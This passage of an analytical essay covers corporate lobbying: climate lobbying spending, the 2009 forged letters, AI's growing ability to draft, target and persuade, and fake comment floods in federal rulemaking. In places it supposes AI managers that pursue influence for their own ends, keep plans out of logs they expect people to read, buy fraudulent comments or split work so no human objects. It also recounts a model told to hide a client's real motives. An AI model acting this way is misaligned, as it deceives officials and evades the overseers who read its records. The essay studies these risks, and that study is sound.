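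Companies spent heavily while Congress was considering the bill. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found them in 64,162 reports. He then estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its reports that contained these terms. If a tenth of the electricity companies' reports in a year contained one, he counted a tenth of their lobbying spending that year. The total from 2000 to 2016 was more than $2 billion, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Annual spending stayed below $50 million until 2006, rose to $362 million in 2009, more than 9 per cent of all lobbying spending that year, and fell once a law was no longer likely.

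Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million, far more than environmental groups and renewable energy firms. Not all of this money was spent against climate policy. Utilities that burned a lot of gas stood to gain from the bill and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies joined both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it. Brulle cites researchers who interpret this as a hedge by firms that preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it came. His figures leave out advertising and public relations, which may cost as much again.

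Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that listed US firms spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The gap is smaller than the public argument would suggest, so if opponents have won more often, money alone probably doesn't explain it.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, by the economists Meng and Rode (2019), is the best attempt to measure what the lobbying achieved. To estimate which companies stood to gain or lose from the Waxman-Markey bill without relying on the companies' own claims, they used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. The price of a bet gave an estimate of the bill's chances. They then checked how each company's share price moved when those chances changed. If a company's shares reliably fell by 1 per cent whenever the bill's chances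 rose by ten percentage points, a rise from zero to 100 per cent would cost the company about 10 per cent of its value.

Companies that expected to gain or lose more from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart, and General Electric was among the biggest spenders on the winning side, according to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*. Meng and Rode used the link between spending and expected gains or losses in a game-theoretic model, and calculated that all the lobbying together had cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, gives the chance as 55 per cent without lobbying and 42 per cent with it. The winners outspent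 the losers, but each dollar from a loser changed the odds more than a dollar from a winner.

Lobbying raised the bill's chance of failing from 45 per cent to 58 per cent. If lobbying never rescued the bill when it would otherwise have failed, it was responsible for 13 of every 58 failures, or about 22 per cent. By this rough estimate, a failed bill would more likely than not have failed without lobbying too. The 13-point change was still very valuable. Earlier research put the climate damage that the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, and 13 per cent of that is about $60 billion, of which the companies' recorded spending was a tiny fraction.

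Meng and Rode observed only one bill and one outcome, so their 13-point estimate depends on assumptions about how companies choose their spending, and a different model could give a different figure. They also can't say why lobbying worked better for companies that stood to lose from the bill. They suggest that such companies may organise more easily, know more about how a policy would affect them, or have more to trade on other issues. AI could help either side organise and predict a policy's effects. Automated companies facing a new restriction would nearly always be among those that stood to lose, the group whose spending had more effect per dollar in 2009.

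Meng and Rode propose giving more free permits to the companies that lobby against the bill, which would reduce opposition but also government revenue. This is uncomfortable because it rewards the companies best able to obstruct a law.

### The forged letters of 2009

Just before the House vote, three members of Congress received forged letters opposing or questioning the bill in the names of local civil rights, women's and older people's groups. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the hearing record of the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, describes how a coal industry coalition paid a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, to generate local opposition. Hawthorn hired a smaller firm, Bonner & Associates, for $43,500. On his first day, a temporary worker at Bonner produced five letters in the name of a Virginia branch of the NAACP,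 the civil rights organisation. Another letter used the name of a dead member of a women's association and the address of another member.

Lawyers for the coalition later reviewed all 58 letters Bonner had submitted. Bonner had already identified 12 as false, and the lawyers doubted two more. Supervisors at the firm knew of the fraud by 22 or 23 June, before the vote on 26 June, but did not reach the congressional offices until July. Bonner blamed a single rogue employee, but Edward Markey, who chaired the committee and had co-written the bill, blamed a lack of oversight along the whole chain.

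The letters seem to have gained the coal companies nothing. Tom Perriello, the congressman who received most of those discussed at the hearing, voted for the bill anyway, and the coalition fined three of its executives. A series of small human acts limited the damage. Someone at Bonner noticed the forgery and told a Hispanic community group whose name the worker had used, and the group told Perriello's office. His staff then searched their post and found five more letters with similar wording.

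### Climate policy in 2025 and 2026

After the bill failed, President Obama turned to the EPA, which already had power over air pollution. The agency must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare, and it had made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009. The Trump administration proposed repealing the finding in 2025 and did so in early 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) describes the finding and its repeal. Rules on methane from oil and gas wells had drawn on the same finding, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court, and Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, according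 to its *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026).

Companies failed to stop the rule in 2009, but it was repealed 17 years later, which shows that an industry's defeats can be temporary. Lobbying may not have caused the repeal, since a president who had campaigned on more drilling would probably have tried to repeal the rule anyway.

Fossil fuel companies now face the kind of lawsuit that exposed the tobacco companies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon Mobil and the Canadian company Suncor over the effects of climate change, and the companies have asked the Supreme Court to block the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*). The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Their ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception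 Case Against Oil Companies*). Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome uncertain after the hearing.

Republicans in Congress have meanwhile introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which went to the House Judiciary Committee in September (Gustin 2026, *Congressional Republicans Aim to Shield Fossil Fuel Companies From Climate Lawsuits*). It would give fossil fuel companies broad immunity from climate laws and lawsuits, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*, a press release from the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns against the bill. If the bill passed, or if the companies won in court, they would keep their money and also avoid much of the forced disclosure that comes with a trial.

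### Delay, doubt and how much they are worth

Tobacco companies avoided oversight by the main federal regulator for more than half a century. Banks had about a decade of light rules, faced stricter ones after a crash, and then got some of those loosened. Fossil fuel companies blocked a national cap on emissions, although other rules took its place for a time. None of the three industries obtained a permanent exemption, but all of them made a great deal of money while regulation was delayed or weakened.

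Lobbying probably achieves less than these cases suggest, because they are notorious ones. Makers of ozone-damaging chemicals also resisted regulation, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals down, 13 years after scientists first warned of the damage. *The science of spin* recounts how manufacturers of asbestos and opioids and the National Football League spread doubt about the harm they caused. In each case, this delayed action but did not prevent it for good.

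Doubt about a harm lasts longest when the harm is slow to appear. Lung cancer appears decades after a person starts smoking, and a warming climate can look like ordinary weather for years. The banks relied more on complexity, which protected them during rulemaking but could not hide a crash. Congress took two years to respond to the 2008 crisis and more than 50 years to give the FDA power over cigarettes. In Critch's production web, the companies make goods cheaper for years before anybody is worse off, so officials would have even less to react to than they had with tobacco.

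The companies usually lost in the end, but that is reassuring only if the harm is reversible and the industry grows slowly. Cigarette sales in 1998 were not vastly greater than in 1954, and the government that finally acted was as powerful as ever. A network of companies that doubled in size each year would be 32 times as large after a five-year delay. If people came to depend on it for food and power in that time, as they do in Critch's story, the companies would need only a temporary delay.

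### Could an automated company's logs replace its whistleblowers?

Some of the checks in these cases did not depend on a company's employees. Brulle used reports that US law requires lobbyists to file, as did Igan and colleagues, and an automated company could file the same reports. A bank's collapse exposes its bad loans. Other checks depended entirely on people inside the company. Williams had to decide that what he was reading was wrong and then risk his job and a lawsuit to take it home. In the forged-letter case, somebody at Bonner had to notice the fraud and admit it to the groups affected. An automated company might have nobody to do either of these things.

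In principle, investigators could learn more from the company's logs than from a leaker, because they could search every instruction, draft and message it had stored. Perriello told the committee that there were often six or seven layers between the people who pay for a campaign and the person who forges a letter. Complete logs from each layer would show who had asked for what, and what each firm did in the days after it learned of the fraud. The tobacco plaintiffs needed years of litigation to establish similar facts.

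But a log stays inside the company until someone with the power to demand it has a reason to, and whistleblowers supply that reason. The documents Williams took helped persuade lawyers that a case against the tobacco companies was worth bringing, and the courts made the companies release the rest of their files only after that. Without an insider, the law would need another trigger, such as random inspections or a duty to send certain records to the regulator routinely. An AI manager could report wrongdoing to the authorities if its developer or owner had set it up to do so, but the owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to choose that.

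Companies would also have strong reasons to keep their logs short or hard for outsiders to get. Tobacco companies had lawyers manage much of their scientific work, and American courts usually protect confidential communications with a lawyer from disclosure. An automated company could route its plans through a law firm in the same way, or delete its records on a schedule, unless the law set how long it must keep them and allowed an outsider to hold a copy.

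Even a complete log has limits that depend on who wanted the lobbying. In owner-directed lobbying, the log should contain the owners' order. Unchecked lobbying involves no such order, but the log would still show what the AI managers did and what profit they expected from it. An AI system that sought influence for its own ends would be the hardest to catch from the log. If it understood that people might read the log, it would have good reason to keep its plans out of it.

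After the scandal, Bonner promised to telephone every group before delivering a letter in that group's name. A congressional office can make the same call itself when it receives a letter. This check requires the least from the company, and it works just as well when no human wrote the letter.

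## Which parts of lobbying can AI already do?

Lobbyists track bills, work out how each would affect their clients, and draft letters and amendments. They also find the official who will decide, argue the case to that official and sometimes to voters, attend meetings, and maintain relationships for years. By late 2026, AI could do most of the reading and writing, and it had beaten expert humans at changing people's minds by text. The meetings and relationships still needed people, and clients pay extra for lobbyists with good connections.

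### Tracking bills and writing to their sponsors

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test from January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, gave OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 the title, official summary and subjects of a bill in the US Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing. He asked the model whether the bill might affect the company, and for an explanation and a confidence level. He checked its answers for 485 pairs of bills and companies.

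The model correctly judged whether a bill affected a company for 75.1 per cent of the pairs. Always answering "no" would have been right for 70.9 per cent, or about 20 fewer pairs, because most of the bills didn't affect the company in question. The model rated its confidence above 90 out of 100 for 433 pairs and got 79 per cent of those right, so it was wrong on more than half of the other 52. OpenAI's previous model got 52.2 per cent right overall, and Nay took the improvement as a sign that models could get better at this work quickly.

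Nay's model now looks primitive. He gave it bill summaries and a short business description, while models in late 2026 can read the full bill together with a company's internal records. An automated company would have an extra advantage because AI would already run its purchasing, pricing and planning. The AI could redo those plans under a proposed rule without asking several departments what the rule would cost them.

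Nay also had the model write to the sponsor of each bill it classified as relevant, asking for changes that would help the company. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill that would make the government negotiate the prices it pays for medicines. The letter warmly supported the bill, including a provision to license a drug to competitors if the negotiations failed, even though these measures would probably have hurt Alkermes.

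Nay then added a few sentences to his instructions. He reminded the model that the company wanted profits and disliked regulation, and told it to give broader reasons for its proposals and hide the real reason. The new letter still praised the bill, but asked the government to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating prices, which would tend to keep them high.

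Any lawyer at Alkermes would have caught the mistake in the original letter. But Nay warned that companies have an incentive to keep reducing human oversight, because automation is cheaper and lobbying campaigns need to move fast. He was less worried about AI systems with their own goals than about a slow drift, in which many automated letters push the law towards results that only look close to what citizens want. He also hoped that AI systems would learn human values from the law, which would work badly if AI had already shaped the law. His evidence shows that a model from 2022 could write a passable letter once someone spelled out the client's interests, but it doesn't show that such a drift had begun.

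### Do legislators take machine-written letters seriously?

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, an even older model, and describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, roughly half written by students and half by GPT-3.

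The legislators replied to the machine-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to those written by people. The gap almost disappeared on gun control and health care, but was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the machine-written emails had obvious faults, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

A reply suggests that the office believed a real voter had written, but an aide may have answered, so it doesn't show that the legislator read the email, let alone changed their mind. The emails were also written as if they came from ordinary citizens, so a company that sent them would be astroturfing. A company writing under its own name doesn't need to fool anyone about who wrote the letter.

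Kreps and Kriner expect officials to respond by trusting their post less. Writing a letter used to take effort, which made letters a useful sign of how much voters cared. If legislators turn to polls and town meetings instead, companies will gain less from fake letters, but genuine letter-writers will lose influence too. (Machine-written comments to federal agencies raise further problems, because an agency must answer the significant ones.)

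### Small changes to the law that are worth a lot to one company

*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a more subtle use of AI, involving what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation. These are small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest. McKay studied 564 amendments to President Obama's health care law that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had directly become amendments, and that a group's donations to particular senators on the committee raised its amendments' chances of passing.

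Microlegislation can be hard to recognise. A 2013 Massachusetts bill would have restricted commercial use of schoolchildren's data collected through online services. Privacy campaigners liked it, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it. According to Sanders and Schneier, the lobbyists wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

Sanders and Schneier argued that AI could search for such changes systematically. A language model would propose enormous numbers of small edits to a bill and predict which ones a human reader would overlook. An economic model would estimate each edit's value to the client. A third system would use records of past votes, donations and alliances to plan how to get the best edit passed. At the time, they called the use of AI in lobbying hypothetical, although they thought the technology for each step already existed.

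Drafting legislation is one part of lobbying that AI can already do. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents can produce legislation and even constitutions, and that they may end up shaping the rules that govern them. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) points out that one legislator or aide with a chatbot is enough to bring AI into the drafting of laws, and that both houses of Congress had projects to test AI for drafting and research.

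Estimating what an edit to a bill is worth is harder because the value depends on how competitors, customers and courts would react, and a company can't learn this from the bill's text. An automated company could calculate the effect on its own costs well, but it would have to guess at those reactions like anybody else.

The supply of drafts was never the main limit on microlegislation. A system could produce a million amendments to a health care bill, but each would still need a senator willing to propose it, and senators don't want to be embarrassed by an amendment they haven't understood. AI would therefore help a company more with choosing its best amendment than with passing many. Sanders and Schneier expect the largest effect in state and local politics, where a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions and a single lobbyist could never have followed every legislature.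 They are probably right, because the cost of monitoring fifty states has protected the smaller ones to some extent, and AI removes most of that cost.

An AI agent can use public records to list the people with formal power over a bill. Congress publishes its committee memberships, sponsors and votes, and candidates must report their donors. It is harder to learn whom those people listen to, or which aide will write the final wording. Much of this is never written down, so someone who used to work in the office still has an advantage.

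### Persuading people by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

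Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them by 6.9. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. It did better on all ten topics, and no single person had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether practice would help by letting 43 of the debaters train against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to write at human speed, sending messages of about 50 words after about 90 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. Slowing it down cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

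So AI seems to win mostly by making more claims in the time available. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

These results should worry officials familiar with Wagner's account of information capture, in which companies wear down an agency by sending more than it can process. But unlike a survey participant, an official has staff to check claims, hears from the other side and often knows the subject. In the experiments, AI's advantage over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The advantage might be smaller still with specialist regulators, who know far more than either group, though the data don't cover people with that much knowledge. AI may do better with members of Congress, who vote on many subjects they know little about.

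The effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same topics again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A short-lived change of mind is enough to win a vote next week, but a company trying to influence a rule that takes two years to write would have to keep returning to the same officials.

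Lobbyists often want voters to do something, such as phone their representative. In a separate experiment by the same team, AI (Claude Opus 4.6) persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than they otherwise would have, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, the effects on opinions and actions were not correlated, and conversations packed with information, which work best on opinions, worked less well on actions. A company would therefore need different methods to change voters' opinions and to get them to act.

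AI might also strengthen the companies that supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues, who list lobbying firms among the possible users, point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on the same few models, those models' developers could decide which positions the models will argue for. An automated company that rented its AI would depend on its supplier in this way, unless it used a model whose weights it could download.

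### Getting people to listen

All of these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

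Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Perhaps the topic rarely came up, or covert arguments are weak even when it does. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to argue about politics.

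The 21-point result may matter more for lobbying. A meeting with an official is an open conversation in which both sides know that one of them wants something. Officials often agree to such meetings, and lobbyists call the ability to get one "access". If the result carried over to officials, a very persuasive AI system could help a company a lot, but only if the company had access. The result may not carry over in full, since officials are used to hearing from people who want to change their minds.

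Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a growing number of political campaigns tried to persuade voters by text message using AI agents that could hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used the technology even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. A company's owners might likewise automate their lobbying, even if they disliked AI, if they thought it would help them win.

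It is less clear whether the messages work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. But in the part of the research that began in August 2025, the human advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots had up to 500 seconds, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK who were asked to imagine a campaign contacting them judged it more harshly if it used AI.

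In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI persuasion was working outside experiments and found none. One reason may be that reaching people still costs money. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but a rival campaign using traditional methods could persuade as many voters by spending at most about twice as much.

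Lobbying firms' use of AI is harder to track than campaigns' use, because US lobbying reports list clients, issues, lobbyists and sums of money, but not the tools firms use. FiscalNote and Quorum, two American companies, sell lobbyists software that tracks bills and uses AI to summarise them, so AI is already part of routine lobbying work. Nay warned about firms letting AI choose a target or send a letter without a person reading it first, but how often this happens is unknown.

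### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbyists are valued partly for their political contacts. If their work were mostly research and argument, AI could soon replace most of them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested how much contacts matter by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24 per cent and stayed down for a long time.

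A lobbyist doesn't lose any knowledge of health policy when a senator retires, so the fall in revenue is a good measure of what the contact was worth. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found a larger fall when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees, as we would expect if clients were paying for access. Still, about three quarters of the revenue remained. Some of it may have come from other contacts, but some must have come from skill and knowledge, which AI can increasingly supply.

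*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) used data from 1999 to 2008 to test whether lobbyists stick to subjects or to people. It found that when a politician moves to a new committee, the lobbyists connected to that politician tend to move too. Matilde Bombardini gave the example of a health lobbyist who is likely to start working on finance once the politician joins the finance committee (University of British Columbia, *Connections trump expertise for U.S. federal lobbyists, study suggests*, 2011).

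Expertise also mattered. Bertrand and colleagues identified a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposite party listened to. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that connections earned a considerably larger premium than expertise, but in the published version they say only that the premium for connections was more consistent.

These prices reflect what clients value, which may differ from what changes policy. A client might overpay for a famous name, or might want early news of a senator's plans more than influence over them. The prices also come from a time when expertise was expensive. If AI makes good analysis available to every client for almost nothing, lobbyists will find it harder to charge for it, and a larger share of their fees will probably come from their contacts. In 2023, Sanders and Schneier expected that AI might put some lobbyists out of work, but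 not the former members of Congress who earn the most.

AI might eventually build relationships of its own. If a company's AI system answered technical questions at any hour and was nearly always right, an official's staff could come to rely on it. After a few years, they might trust it as they would a human contact who had never misled them. We can't judge how likely this is from the persuasion experiments, because the participants and persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

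### Could an automated company hire human lobbyists?

Until then, an automated company could hire people with contacts. AI managers have already hired human workers, as Mona did for the café in Stockholm. Hiring a lobbying firm takes little more than a contract and a payment, and the lobbyist wouldn't need to meet anyone from the company. The coal companies behind the forged letters of 2009 also worked through intermediaries.

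Price would not be much of an obstacle. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had earlier estimated that losing a connection to a senator cut a lobbyist's revenue by 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year, which implies total revenue of about $885,000 a year from all clients. Prices have risen since, but a company with $100 million at stake in a rule could still buy all of one well-connected lobbyist's time and come out ahead if doing so raised the rule's chances by two percentage points.

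Hiring people therefore lets an AI system cover most of the lobbying work it can't do itself. The system would read every bill, find the amendment worth having and write the brief, and a hired lobbyist would take the brief to the right office.

Thousands of automated companies could not all lobby equally well through personal contacts. Only a few people have worked for any one senator, and a senator has limited time for meetings. If more companies competed for the same contacts, fees would rise faster than the number of meetings. AI can produce an almost unlimited number of letters and amendments, but a powerful official can't hold many more conversations unless staff or the official's own AI systems take over more of them.

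A human lobbyist also restores some of the restraint that an automated company lacks. Lobbyists who depend on a senator's trust have a strong reason to check what they pass on, because a false figure could lose them the contact that their other clients pay for. This may protect against invented facts better than the judgment of the survey participants, who could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

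The chance that a human lobbyist will refuse the work is a much weaker safeguard against accurate arguments for a harmful rule. Tobacco companies could still hire lobbyists for decades after doctors knew that cigarettes killed people, so in owner-directed lobbying, the owners could probably find someone to carry out most unpleasant instructions. In unchecked lobbying, the lobbyist might be the only person to see what the AI managers were planning, and could refuse or alert the board. But the managers could divide the work among several firms, for ordinary reasons of cost or expertise, and then no single lobbyist would see enough of the plan to object.

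## Can floods of fake or machine-written comments change a regulation?

US agencies invite public comments on most of the rules they propose. Anyone can send one, including a company that has no human staff or can't get a meeting with an official. Campaigners have already flooded agencies with fake comments, and in the largest known case they did it without modern AI.

A comment flood is a very large number of comments, genuine or not, that an organised campaign sends to one proceeding. It might sway the decision by convincing officials that the public wants something. It might hide what the public really thinks, even if the decision stays the same. It might also give the agency's staff more comments than they can read and answer. A flood can have one of these effects without the others.

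### What an agency has to do with a comment

Notice and comment ends with a final rule that includes the agency's response to the comments, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The agency must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

The agency must consider every relevant point and answer the significant ones, but it doesn't have to change the rule because of any of them. It also doesn't count comments as votes, so 100,000 copies of the same letter give it no more arguments to answer than one copy would. But if a single engineer shows that a required safety device doesn't work, the agency has to deal with that, and a court may strike down the rule if it doesn't. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, told GAO that their legal duties are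 the same however many comments arrive.

Most proposals attract little attention. GAO picked ten proposed tax rules at random and found that one had received 11,050 comments, while four had received five or fewer. When a proposal draws so few comments, a few hundred messages could easily outnumber everyone else's.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated and found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

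A campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported the repeal. The group spent $4.2 million on them, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. On the other side, a 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not find out who sent another 1.6 million on that side, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States.

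Broadband for America hired six lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details and sell them. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards and ask them to support the campaign. Instead, they made up people's consent. In one case described in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The advertising firm claimed its adverts had persuaded 1.5 million people to take part. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

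James obtained internal documents showing that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. She found that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. But she found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so she did not conclude that they had broken New York law. She wrote in her report that the companies' conduct raised "serious concerns", according to Law&Crime.

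New York collected penalties from the contractors but none from the companies that paid for the comments. Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, and three more firms, including the California advertising firm, agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The total is slightly more than the industry had spent on the campaign. The first three firms had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, and fake comments in other rulemakings came to over a million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

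Unchecked lobbying by an automated company might look much like this. The broadband companies wanted a large number of comments and didn't look closely at how their contractors got them. An AI manager that bought a million supportive comments from the cheapest supplier could produce the same fraud, and the company's owners could truthfully say they had known nothing about it. If the law punishes only the supplier, the owners have little reason to check where the comments came from.

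Most of the fake comments were crude, and at least ten were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley". Software took a template and swapped words and phrases for synonyms, which left a pattern that researchers could recognise afterwards. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (Weiss, 2019) cites an analysis in which just 20 campaigns accounted for 17 million of the comments.

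### Did the flood help repeal net neutrality?

The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two in December 2017, and it would almost certainly have done so without the fake comments. President Trump's election had given Republicans a majority on the commission, and they could easily overturn the rules but had to take comments first, as WGXC's *James, in report, says broadband industry faked millions of comments* (2021) notes. Pai had voted against the rules when the commission adopted them in 2015. The commissioners split three to two along party lines in 2015, 2017 and 2024, so anyone who knew which party had the majority could have predicted each result. The 2024 vote, under a Democratic majority, brought the rules back, but a court struck them down in 2025.

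Counting the comments wouldn't have helped the industry much, because the other side had about 9.3 million fake comments, slightly more than the industry's own. The FCC said in its repeal order that it had not relied on the mass of comments that merely expressed support or opposition. That position suited an agency with a discredited comment record, but it is also how the procedure is supposed to work.

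The flood did much more to hide public opinion. Weiss cites estimates that about 800,000 comments were unique and probably authentic, and that perhaps more than 99 per cent of those opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments care far more about a subject than most, so these comments don't measure what Americans in general thought. They were still the most informative ones submitted, and fake comments outnumbered them by more than 20 to 1.

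Researchers had trouble even working out which side had sent more comments. Two years after the comment period closed, but before James finished her investigation, Weiss put the total at about 17 million comments for the repeal and 5 million against it. If at least 9.3 million fake comments were against it, the second figure was too low by at least 4 million.

As the phrase "intellectual cover" suggests, a flood of comments can also help an official who has already decided. Pai did not need persuading, but a politician who expects criticism may like to point to millions of supporters. This probably matters less than the broadband industry hoped, because reporters found signs of fraud while the proceeding was still open, and the comments became an embarrassment.

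### A test on a Medicaid proposal

Weiss, then a student at Harvard, wanted to know what would happen if fake comments did not share a template. In 2019 Idaho was seeking federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people with low incomes. Weiss trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments people had sent about earlier proposals, and wrote a program that submitted the model's output to the federal comment website.

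Over four days in October, the program submitted 1,001 comments. Weiss stopped when they made up more than half of the 1,810 submitted by then, and formally withdrew them. Many were relevant to the proposal, discussing how many people would lose coverage, what the change would cost the government, the paperwork it would create, and personal experiences the model had invented.

Weiss then gave 108 people in an online survey some practice on easier examples and asked them to sort a selection of comments into human-written and machine-written ones. They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

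In the test, a federal website accepted the comments and ordinary readers couldn't spot them. Weiss withdrew them before the decision, so the test couldn't show whether they would have affected it. Officials who know Medicaid well might also have been more suspicious than the survey participants. But the model had only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and officials would find a current model's comments much harder to spot.

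The result is more worrying because of the proceeding chosen. Federal officials must reject a Medicaid proposal of this kind if it doesn't serve the programme's objectives, and courts had already blocked similar plans in three states after officials failed to properly consider comments warning of this problem. So the content of a comment could matter in court, even though the number of comments didn't. The 2017 flood contained real but repetitive opinions submitted under fake identities. Machine-written comments can also contain invented facts, such as a made-up patient who lost treatment, and an agency that takes them seriously may base a rule on something that never happened.

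### Southern California's gas heaters

The best evidence that a flood of comments changed a decision comes from California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set targets for manufacturers to sell electric models and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent six tons of nitrogen oxide pollution a day and about 2,500 early deaths.

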